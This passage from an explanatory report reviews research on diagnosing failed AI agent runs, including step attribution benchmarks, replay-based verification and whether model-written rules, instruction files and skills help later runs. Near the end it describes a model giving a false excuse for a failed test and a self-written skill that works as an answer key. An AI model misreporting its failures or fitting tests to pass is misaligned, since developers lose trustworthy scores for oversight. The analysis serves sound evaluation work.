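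VEX² was the only method to beat plain retrying with every model on both benchmarks. Its gains ranged from 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points on MiniWoB and from 8 to 17 on WebShop, though with GLM-4.7-FlashX they were small enough that they could be due to chance. The method still uses information from the trace, such as the color the agent had already selected correctly, but it doesn't base every remaining attempt on one explanation.

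## Can a model find the step at which an agent run went wrong?

Debugging an agent run is harder than debugging a single wrong answer because the developer first has to find which of perhaps dozens of steps caused the failure. A mistake in step 3 may have no visible effect until step 40. A run can also contain several mistakes, each serious enough to ruin it, and the error message the developer notices may be only a symptom.

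Developers can give a model the trace of a failed run and ask it to find the step where the run went wrong. In published tests, models often identify which agent in a team was responsible but rarely identify the step. The best 2026 methods find the step in about half of short runs and fewer than a third of long ones. People also disagree about which step was at fault, so some researchers now test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and running the agent again.

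### The decisive error

Suppose a customer asks a team of agents what it will cost to cancel a €400 hotel booking. The hotel charges 30 percent, so the right answer is €120, but the team answers €80.

| Step | What happens | What correcting only this step would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks the search agent for the hotel's cancellation policy | Nothing, because the step is correct |
| 2 | The search agent opens last year's policy and reports a fee of 20 percent | The team answers €120 |
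| 3 | The booking agent looks up the price, €400 | Nothing, because the step is correct |
| 4 | The calculator crashes with an error message, runs again and returns €80 | The team still answers €80 |
| 5 | The checker, whose job is to compare the answer with the current policy, approves it | The checker sends the answer back, and the team answers €120 |

Without the crash in step 4, the run would still have produced the wrong answer, only sooner. The crash is easy to mistake for the cause because step 4 is the only step with an error message.

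Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition that rules the crash out. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the mistake at step t was decisive. When several mistakes qualify, the researchers choose the earliest:

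t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

Steps 2 and 5 both qualify here, so t* is 2.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they treat the run as recoverable until that agent misses it. The decisive step is 5 by their definition. The two definitions suggest different repairs, one to the search agent and one to the checker. A developer who asks a model where a run went wrong without specifying a definition could get either answer.

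### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. The tasks were questions that required searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and had up to 130 steps.

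GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, when it didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
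| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

For the generated teams, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing would. Reading the whole log worked much better for naming the agent. That task is easier because a team has only a few agents, and a model can name the right one even when it blames the wrong action. In a later test reported in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 6.9 percent.

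A model that picks the wrong step can still be close enough to help. When GPT-4o read the whole log, its answer was within five steps of the human label in 43 percent of the Magentic-One runs. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the exact step.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding up the diagnoses of many failures. All three methods blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as did the human annotators. The totals could help a developer choose which agent to work on first, even if many individual diagnoses are wrong. But this agreement is weak evidence of skill, because a model that blamed that agent every time would also have agreed with the annotators about which agent failed most often.

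Some of the low scores came from miscounting steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *DoVer* and found that GPT-4o named a step number higher than the number of steps in the log in 13.8 percent of the Magentic-One runs and 20.6 percent of the runs by generated teams. When they numbered each step in the log, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 6.0 to 20.7 percent on Magentic-One and from 15.3 to 40.5 percent on the generated teams. GPT-5, which also received the instructions given to the human annotators, reached 23.6 and 45.8 percent. In these tests, the models were given the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to answer. Developers can also number the steps in a trace before pasting it into a model.

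Specialized methods have improved on this somewhat. *FALAT* (2026) introduces a method that uses the dependencies between steps to guide its search, and reports 46.0 percent on the generated teams and 29.1 percent on Magentic-One. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites 51.6 percent as the best published result for the generated teams.

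### What the trace leaves out

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that the missing input makes at least 21 percent of the cases impossible to diagnose reliably. In the hotel example, a log of outputs would show the search agent reporting a 20 percent fee, but not whether it had ignored this year's policy or never received it.

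The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs by three systems, including one that fixes software bugs. It records the inputs to each step (prompts, messages and tool results) and metadata on how each system was set up. A diagnosing agent that looked through the traces found the step that went wrong in 30 percent of runs when given the full traces, 19 percent without the inputs, and 17 percent without the inputs or the metadata. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66 to 54 percent.

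Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The diagnosing agent was right 8 percent of the time when the decisive step came in the first third of the run, 19 percent in the middle third and 52 percent in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often shows only after later steps fail, while a late mistake tends to leave a clear contradiction nearby.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find every error in a trace and classify it, for example as a formatting error or a badly chosen tool. Human annotators marked 841 errors in the 148 traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. On traces of agents answering research questions, it scored 54.6 percent for locating errors, but only 18.3 percent for getting both the location and the type right. On traces of agents fixing software, it scored 23.8 and 5.0 percent.

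The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, too long for the context windows of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models in this study are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But nearly every model scored zero at recognizing when an agent had lost or forgotten information from its context, and this difficulty is likely to last because it involves noticing that something is missing.

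### How far people agree

The quality of the labels limits a model's measured accuracy, and people also find it hard to identify the step where a run went wrong. The three experts who labeled Who&When spent 84 hours on it in total and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. They settled these cases by discussion, so the published labels look more certain than the original judgments.

Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels for 29 of the Magentic-One runs and found 14 of them doubtful. In seven, they saw no clear error at the labeled step. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, each of which went wrong in a different way. Five involved a misunderstanding between agents. In one of these, the orchestrator, which plans the work and instructs the other agents, told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The web-browsing agent clicked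 on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents had made a mistake, but the benchmark allows only one to be labeled as responsible.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the 15 clear cases and 7 percent of the 14 doubtful ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 24 percent. The samples are small, and doubtful cases may also be harder, but the gap suggests that some of the models' apparent errors are reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

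For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. TRAIL's reviewers changed the annotations on 5.3 to 5.6 percent of the steps they checked, but they were correcting existing labels. People who labeled the same traces independently would probably disagree more.

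### Failures with no decisive step

Some failed runs have no step at which the agent made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers in τ-bench, a benchmark that judges success by the final state of a database. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent) by a small Llama model. In the other 530, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

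For these failures, the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right for 67 to 96 percent of failures in three groups of runs where giving up was common. GPT-4o did worse than the rule in all three groups because it tended to name an earlier cause.

The researchers told another judge, Mistral Small 24B, that giving up counts as the decisive step. Its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 percent on one group of airline runs, so most of its errors there had come from using a different definition. On another group, its accuracy rose from 5 to 31 percent, still far below the 67 percent achieved by always naming the last step.

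Who&When is less vulnerable to this shortcut. Always naming the first step scores 15.9 percent on the generated teams, less than a third of the best published result, so the better methods must be using information in the log. But on Magentic-One, always naming the last step scores 12 percent, which is higher than Zhang and colleagues' best reported result of 8.8 percent.

How often a decisive step exists depends on the agent and the task. In a newer version of τ-bench, Naagarajan and Streif confirmed a decisive step in 87 percent of GPT-4.1's failures on telecom tasks. A developer who asks "Which step went wrong?" assumes that a step did, and a model may name one even when the agent simply stopped too soon. It helps to check first whether the agent could still have finished the task from where it stopped.

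### Changing the step and running again

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment that developers can run if their scaffold can restore an earlier state. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", automates this. It first divides the log into trials, each with a plan and the agents' attempt to carry it out. For each trial, a model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason. Another call to the model turns this hypothesis into an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it gave another agent. DoVer then restores the state just before the edited message, inserts the new version and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

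In the hotel example, the hypothesis might be that the search agent used an old policy. DoVer can't rewrite the search agent's reply, so it would change the planner's request to ask for the policy that applies this year, then rerun every later step. If the team now answered €120, that would support the hypothesis. An edit aimed at the crash in step 4 would leave the answer at €80.

Ma and colleagues called a hypothesis confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeeded. Otherwise, they checked whether the agents had followed the edit in at least two replays. If the agents hadn't, they called the hypothesis undecided. If the agents had, they called it partly confirmed when the agents got more than 20 percent further through the task's main milestones, and refuted when they didn't. The table shows the results for Magentic-One, with GPT-4o used for both the agents and the diagnosis.

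| Tasks | Trials edited | Replays that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench web tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions of mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA questions of the easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In a test on math problems with a different team of agents, 49 percent of replays succeeded. These rates are per replay. Most of the failed Magentic-One runs had several trials, so the share of runs fixed by at least one edit is probably higher.

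Across the three rows, the replays confirmed 49 of the 234 hypotheses, partly confirmed 16, refuted 46 and left 123 undecided. Excluding the undecided ones, the replays refuted about 41 percent. The model formed all of these hypotheses by reading the log, and a developer who didn't run the replays could not have told which ones to discard.

One of the model's refuted hypotheses, for a question about a train timetable, was that the web browser had failed to find a data file. The log showed that the browser had already opened the file. When DoVer instructed the browser to open it, the browser did so, but the run failed again.

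One undecided case involved a paper linked at the bottom of a web page. DoVer's edit instructed the web browser to jump to the bottom, but the browser had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead, so the replay didn't test the idea. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved this case and two other undecided ones.

### What a successful replay proves

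A successful replay is better evidence than a plausible reading of the log, but some successes could be luck. If an unedited replay succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least two of three succeed is 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.3, about 22 percent of hypotheses would count as confirmed even if the edits did nothing.

Values of that size are plausible. The agents had failed each task only once before DoVer intervened, and on the math problems they had failed 214 of 2,400. They might have solved many of those 214 on a second attempt. A fair control would resume from the same state without an edit, to show how much the edit added.

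Ma and colleagues instead compared DoVer with two methods that critique the run after it has finished. In one, the model criticized its final answer and wrote a new one. In the other, the agents received the criticism and worked for one more round. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed runs on GAIA questions of mixed difficulty. This suggests that a diagnosis is more useful when the agents can go back to the point where the run went wrong, as Lai did when testing the new rule at HOAi. But DoVer had far more chances to succeed, because it replayed each of 99 trials three times.

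The model that wrote DoVer's edits also saw the correct answer to the task. It was asked for a minimal fix, but knowing the answer could still have helped it choose a better search or plan, so the success rates may be lower on a live product.

Even with a good control, a successful replay shows only that the edit was enough to fix the run, not that the model's reason for it was right. A failed replay is ambiguous too. If the hotel's price had also been wrong in step 3, correcting the outdated policy in step 2 would not have produced the right answer.

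Replays have done less to help models name the right step. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues let the diagnosing agent rerun the system from the steps it suspected, to see what would have happened if those steps had gone differently. Its accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or about six more runs out of 220, which could easily be chance. Replays can't help much if the model doesn't suspect the decisive step.

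### Overlooking one's own mistakes

An agent asked to find the error in its own run may miss one that another model might catch. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in user messages and in models' own output. The models corrected the errors in user messages but failed to correct the same errors in their own output, which Tsui calls a "self-correction blind spot". Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed much of the gap, which suggests that the models could recognize the error but usually carried on without checking.

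The planted errors make the comparison fair but less realistic, because the model's own reasoning didn't produce them. A developer who asks "Why did you do that?" interrupts the model and directs it back to its output, much as "Wait" does. The blind spot is therefore more worrying for an agent that has to notice a mistake in the middle of a run than for one that answers questions afterward.

Models can also be poor at diagnosing their own work when it is shown to them as somebody else's log. GPT-4o ran the agents in Who&When and then did poorly at finding their mistakes. In DoVer's tests on GAIA questions of mixed difficulty, Ma and colleagues kept the GPT-4o agents but replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B for the diagnosis. The success rate was 16.9 percent with Qwen and 17.6 percent with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no clear advantage in debugging agents that ran on the same model, but the two models differ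 in general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging one's own work.

### Evidence from outside the model

A diagnosis improves when the model gets information that it couldn't have produced by rereading its own output. In Self-Debugging, a method that Xinyun Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model wrote a program, explained the code in its own words and then revised it. Explanation alone brought small gains on a benchmark of database queries. Gains were larger on other benchmarks where the model could also run tests and see which failed. Those benchmarks posed different problems, so the comparison isn't exact, and the models are long out of date. But a failed test gives the model a fact about the program, whereas its own explanation may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

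Giving the model the correct answer to the original question also helps. When GPT-4o read the logs of Who&When's generated teams one step at a time, it found the faulty step in 25.5 percent of runs with the answer and 15.3 percent without it. On TraceElephant, the diagnosing agent's accuracy fell from 30.3 to 26.1 percent without the answer.

Without outside evidence, a model may not even be able to detect whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif gave Mistral Small 24B the transcripts of 660 customer service runs, 64 of which had succeeded, and asked whether each had failed. It labeled 99 percent of them failures, and the failure probabilities it gave separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. Both kinds of run can end with the same polite message, and the difference is in the database, which a program can check directly.

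## Do instructions written by a model after a failure improve later runs?

A developer who accepts a model's diagnosis often saves it as a rule. The rule then affects later runs, including many that would have gone well without it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the rule can mislead an agent for months, much longer than the hour a developer may waste on a wrong explanation in a chat.

Model-written instructions have improved later runs when the model could try things, see the results and revise. When models wrote instructions without that feedback, later runs either succeeded less often or cost more without succeeding more often. Developers often do something in between by turning one explanation of one failure into a permanent rule. Researchers have rarely tested this practice directly.

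### Where a rule can go

Suppose a coding agent has run a project's tests against the live database, and the developer wants to stop it from doing so again. The developer could put a rule against this in any of four places.

| Form | What reaches the model in later runs | The rule in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The whole file, in every session | A line telling the agent to use only the test database |
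| Skill | A name and a one-line description, then the rest if the agent opens the skill | A page on running tests, with a script that picks the right database |
| Tool description | The description, in every request that offers the tool | A note that the tool needs the test database's address |
| Scaffold code | Only what the code sends | A check that blocks the live database |

The agent can misread or ignore the first three, but the check in the code works whatever the agent does. The instruction file takes up space in every session, even when nobody is running tests. A skill takes up almost none until the agent opens it, but the agent has to recognize from one line that it needs the skill.

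### A tool description rewritten after dozens of trials

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic describes an agent it built to test tools that connect through MCP, a standard way of linking models to outside software. When given a flawed tool, the agent tested it dozens of times, found bugs and subtleties in how it worked, and rewrote the tool's description to help other agents avoid the same failures. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time, which Anthropic attributes to their avoiding most mistakes.

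Unlike a model that only explains a failure, the agent could test its explanation. If it wrongly guessed that a tool needed dates in a certain format, the next call would fail and it could guess again. A developer who asks "Why did that call fail?" and saves the answer gets only the model's first guess.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks. It also doesn't compare the new description with one tidied up by a person, so some of the gain may have come from clearer writing. The 40 percent figure measures time rather than success, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's claim in the same passage that Claude 4 models can diagnose a failure from a prompt and a description of what went wrong.

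### Lists of lessons and the feedback they need

An agent can also collect lessons from many tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which gives one model three jobs. The Generator attempts a task. The Reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from what worked and what didn't. The Curator turns those lessons into short entries for a list that the Generator will see next time. Ordinary code adds the entries and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it was helpful or harmful.

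The researchers tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1. In some tests, the model built the list on training tasks and then used it unchanged. In others, it added to the list after each test question. The table shows the scores, in percent, when the Reflector could and couldn't see the correct answers.

| Benchmark and when the model built the list | No list | List, answers shown | List, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
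| AppWorld, before the test | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| AppWorld, during the test | 42.4 | Not reported | 59.5 |
| Formula, before the test | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, during the test | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER, before the test | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, during the test | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. Code that fails usually produces an error, so the Reflector could learn a lot without the answers. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and picking the wrong one produces no error. Without the answers, the list barely helped when the model built it beforehand, and accuracy fell below the original level when the model built it during the test. Zhang and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can pollute the list. Accuracy on Formula, which involves financial calculations, improved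 either way, perhaps because some calculation mistakes are easy to spot.

Before saving a rule, a developer can see whether the agent's failures produce error messages or failed tests that a model can check its lessons against. HOAi's telephone agent had no such signal, because a call that ends too early looks like a normal one unless somebody reads the conversation.

The Reflector, ACE's separate diagnosis step, accounted for a small part of the gain on AppWorld. With the answers shown, ACE raised the score by 17.0 points. Without the Reflector, and with only one pass through the training tasks, it still gained 12.7. Adding the Reflector brought the gain to 14.4, and repeated passes added the rest. This suggests that more careful diagnosis adds less than having a list of lessons at all. It doesn't show that diagnosis is useless, because the simpler version still drew lessons from the agent's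 attempts.

ACE doesn't help every agent. In Bai and colleagues' shopping tests, it did worse than plain retrying with one of the three models.

### Can a summary replace the trace?

Researchers have also automated changes to scaffolds, the code that controls what a model stores, looks up and sees. The loop resembles a prompt optimizer's, but one model rewrites another model's scaffold instead of its prompt. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write the new scaffolds. Their system scores each candidate on a set of tasks and saves its code, scores and traces as files. In the next round, Claude searches these files for reasons earlier candidates failed, then proposes new ones. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

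One of their experiments bears directly on self-explanations because it replaced the traces with a model's summaries of them. In this text classification task, GPT-OSS-120B received labeled examples one at a time and had to learn, for instance, which criminal charge fits a case description. Claude wrote scaffolds for GPT-OSS-120B under three conditions.

| What Claude could read about earlier candidates | Median accuracy of its scaffolds | Best accuracy |
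|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing to the scores. In a separate comparison, the researchers had Claude write scaffolds without building on earlier candidates, and these reached a median of 34.0 percent and a best of 44.2 percent. Claude therefore did about as well with only summaries to read as it did starting from scratch each time.

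Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out details needed to trace a failure back to an earlier decision in the code. This is plausible because a scaffold's choice about what to store may cause a failure many steps later, and a model summarizing the run has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter.

The experiment covered only one kind of task, and the scores come from the tasks that Claude was using to improve the scaffolds. The scaffold chosen from the full search scored 48.6 percent on held-out cases, compared with 40.9 percent for ACE, so the search found a scaffold that worked on new inputs. But the researchers didn't report held-out scores for the versions without traces.

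A model's diagnosis can still be useful despite this result. When Claude had the traces, it had to work out why a candidate had failed, and its conclusions led to better code. Passing on a model's account without the traces failed. A developer who asks an agent why it failed and pastes only the answer into a coding tool does much the same thing. It would be better to give the tool the trace as well.

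In a search on command-line tasks, Claude also tested a diagnosis. Its first two candidates each combined a structural fix with changes to the prompt, and both scored worse than before. Claude suspected the prompt changes they shared, so it tried the structural fixes separately. After more failures, it switched to a safer change that added to the existing code without altering it, which became the best candidate of the search.

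The gains outside text classification were smaller. For olympiad math, Claude wrote code that finds similar solved problems and shows them to the model. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used to develop the code. Ordinary keyword search over the same problems raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so Claude's code added only 1.3 points more.

On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Claude's scaffold solved 76.4 percent with Opus 4.6. The human-designed scaffold Claude started from solved 74.7 percent, a difference of about one and a half tasks. The researchers used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They looked for answers copied into the code, but an improvement can still fit those tasks better than new ones.

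### Instructions written without a failure

Developers often have an agent write its own instruction file before it starts work on a project. Many coding tools include a command for this. More than 60,000 public code repositories now contain an instruction file, some written by people and some by models.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents. They used four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents worked on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. The researchers ran the projects' tests on each agent's code.

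Model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percent on the popular projects and 2 percent on the others, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The files clearly raised the cost, by 20 and 23 percent respectively. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent, which could also be due to chance, and raised the cost by up to 19 percent.

In a direct comparison of the two kinds of file, the developers' files did better (p = 0.038, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if there were no real difference). This was the only significant result among four comparisons of success rates, so it is weak evidence that people write better files.

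The agents followed the instructions. They used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests, read more files and took more steps, but the extra work that the instructions asked for rarely helped them solve the task. The instruction files often included a project overview, but agents with an overview didn't find the relevant code any sooner.

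Gloaguen and colleagues also had stronger models write the files for two weaker ones. Success rose by 2 percent on the popular projects and fell by 3 percent on the others. They recommend leaving out model-written files for now, and limiting human-written ones to requirements an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss when models wrote their own skills. Their benchmark contains 87 tasks, from analyzing flood risk to editing spreadsheets, and skills selected from public collections or written by experts. To test self-written skills, they told an agent to read each task and write skills for it, but not to solve it directly. A new session then attempted the task with those skills. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

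| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Bad advice explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues read a small sample of traces, chosen because the conditions had produced very different results. In 10 of the 12 traces from Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened or mentioned its new skills, so they can't have misled it, and the reason for much of the lower score is unclear. A few runs were also missing, but counting them all as passes would recover only about 3 points of Gemini's 11.5-point loss. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the attempt before the second session produced an answer.

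When agents did use their skills, they could confidently repeat a mistake. For one task, Claude had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the scan was in millimeters and included a script to convert the units. The agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept millimeters too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

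In the self-written skill that most clearly helped, Claude had named the faulty parts of the app and listed the items the test would check. The skill was effectively an answer key for that task and would have been little use on another.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of work on skills, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average on an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the tasks and some of the skills changed between versions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Self-written skills showed no overall benefit on either version.

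The curated skills probably look better here than they would in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

### Why some model-written instructions work

These results are compatible because the models had different information when they wrote the instructions. The tool-testing agent learned how a tool behaved by using it. On AppWorld, ACE received feedback on which code had failed. Meta-Harness ran every new scaffold before building on it. In contrast, the instruction files mostly repeated what an agent could learn by reading the project. The self-written skills came from a model that had not yet attempted the task.

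An instruction is most useful when it supplies something the next agent lacks and would struggle to find. In one SkillsBench task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a curated skill that named the United States Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to call it in Python, they passed 68.5 percent of the time. If a failed run reveals such a fact, a model may be able to write an equally useful rule.

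The studies of instruction files and skills tested instructions written before any failure, so they don't show that rules written after failures are useless. The successes came from models that had repeated trials, reliable feedback or many candidates to choose from. Lai's rule at HOAi had none of these, so the successes don't show that a rule like it, based on one conversation, will work.

A developer can make their setup more like the successful cases by letting the agent try the task again before it writes the rule. For example, if the agent suspects that a search tool rejects long queries, it can send a short query and a long one, then base the rule on what it observes.

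### The cost of old rules

Each new rule may look harmless, but the file keeps growing, and two sensible rules can conflict. HOAi's agent now stays on the line unless a caller clearly indicates that they are finished. If callers later complained that the agent kept them on the line after they were finished, the developer might add a rule to end calls promptly once the agent has dealt with the request. Both rules would then apply to a caller who hears the answer and says only "thank you". The model would have to guess which rule mattered more, and if the developer asked it about the next failure, it might attribute the failure to either one.

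A rule written for a cause that doesn't exist is especially hard to notice. Suppose an agent fails on 10 percent of runs and the developer adds a rule that does nothing. The chance that the next ten runs all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they do, the developer will have a good reason to keep the rule. Six months later, nobody may remember which failure it was supposed to prevent, and deleting it will seem riskier than keeping it.

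A rule that addresses a real problem can still do damage elsewhere. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code did so despite weeks of testing, and most developers test a new rule much less than that.

It is harder to say how many rules are too many. In SkillsBench, skills raised the pass rate by 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 points on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Length showed a similar pattern:

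| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Gain from skills, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that too much material creates extra work or conflicting guidance, but they compared different tasks instead of adding text to the same ones. Tasks that need four skills may be harder to help with, and the bottom row covers only five tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the length of instruction files had no significant effect on success. It is reasonable to worry that extra text dilutes the model's attention, but neither study measures this well.

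Saved skills can also help less when an agent has to choose among them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks in which agents always had the curated skills available. Performance was best when the researchers told the agents to load all of them. It fell when the agents had to decide which to load, and fell again when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills. A developer who saves a new skill after every failure gradually creates the same conditions, so each addition can make the good skills harder to find.

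Good skills can also interfere with work the agent already does well. In the current version of SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower scores with curated skills. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself, or introduced software that it couldn't debug. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only 4 of the 54 attempts at that task, so some of these losses may be chance. *SoK* reports a drop of 39.3 points on one task in the earlier version.

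Rules can also remain in a prompt after the model they were written for is replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that shorter prompts focused on the desired outcome usually work better than long descriptions of the process. It presents this as a change from GPT-5.4, the model that Lai was debugging. A detailed procedure that an older model needed may therefore make a newer one perform worse.

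Prompt caching makes long lists of rules cheaper than their length suggests. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that the cache supplied 91.8 percent of the input tokens, cutting input costs by 82.6 percent. But caching doesn't remove the cost of the extra work that rules create. In the study of instruction files, agents took about 2.5 to 4 more steps per task when they had a model-written file.

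Asking a model to shorten the whole file of lessons can lower an agent's accuracy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on AppWorld, a model rewrote an agent's file after each task. After 60 tasks, the file contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored with no lessons. ACE avoids this by changing individual entries instead of rewriting the whole file.

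Removing rules one at a time and measuring the effect is safer. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) describes this kind of ablation for scaffolds that a model had built. The researchers removed the controller, which coordinates the steps of a run, and repeated every test task. Scores fell by 13.4 points for a Gemini model, 4.8 for a Qwen model and 1.0 for GPT-OSS, but only the Gemini drop was too large to attribute to chance. A controller was therefore worth keeping for the Gemini model but may have been unnecessary for the other two.

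## What goes wrong when an evaluation is changed to fit the explanation?

When a developer asks a model why it failed a test, the model may answer that the question was ambiguous, or that the rubric (the written criteria for grading) did not require what the grader wanted. Sometimes this is true, and the developer should correct the test. But changing the test to fit a false explanation makes the score less informative, and developers usually rely on the score to notice mistakes.

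Suppose a homeowners' association charged its members $1,150 in 2024 and $1,200 in 2025, and a test asks its assistant for the 2025 fee. The test could fail for any of these reasons:

| What is at fault | The assistant's answer | Why the test fails | What the model might answer when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | $1,150 | The amount is wrong | "The question was ambiguous about the year" |
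| The test | $1,200 | The test accepts only "$1,200.00" | "The amount was right but the format was different" |
| The judge | $1,200 | The judge wants a breakdown of the fee, although the rubric asks only for the amount | "The rubric did not require a breakdown" |

These three failures look identical in a list of results. The excuse about the year is false, because the question specifies 2025, and the other two are true. The developer can tell them apart by reading the question, the test and the rubric, but not by how convincing the model's answer sounds.

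### Tests that rejected correct answers

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case in which it was right to blame the test. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent until a researcher at Anthropic found several problems with the evaluation. The grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, some tasks were ambiguous, and others had random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. Fixing these problems and using a less restrictive scaffold raised the score to 95 percent.

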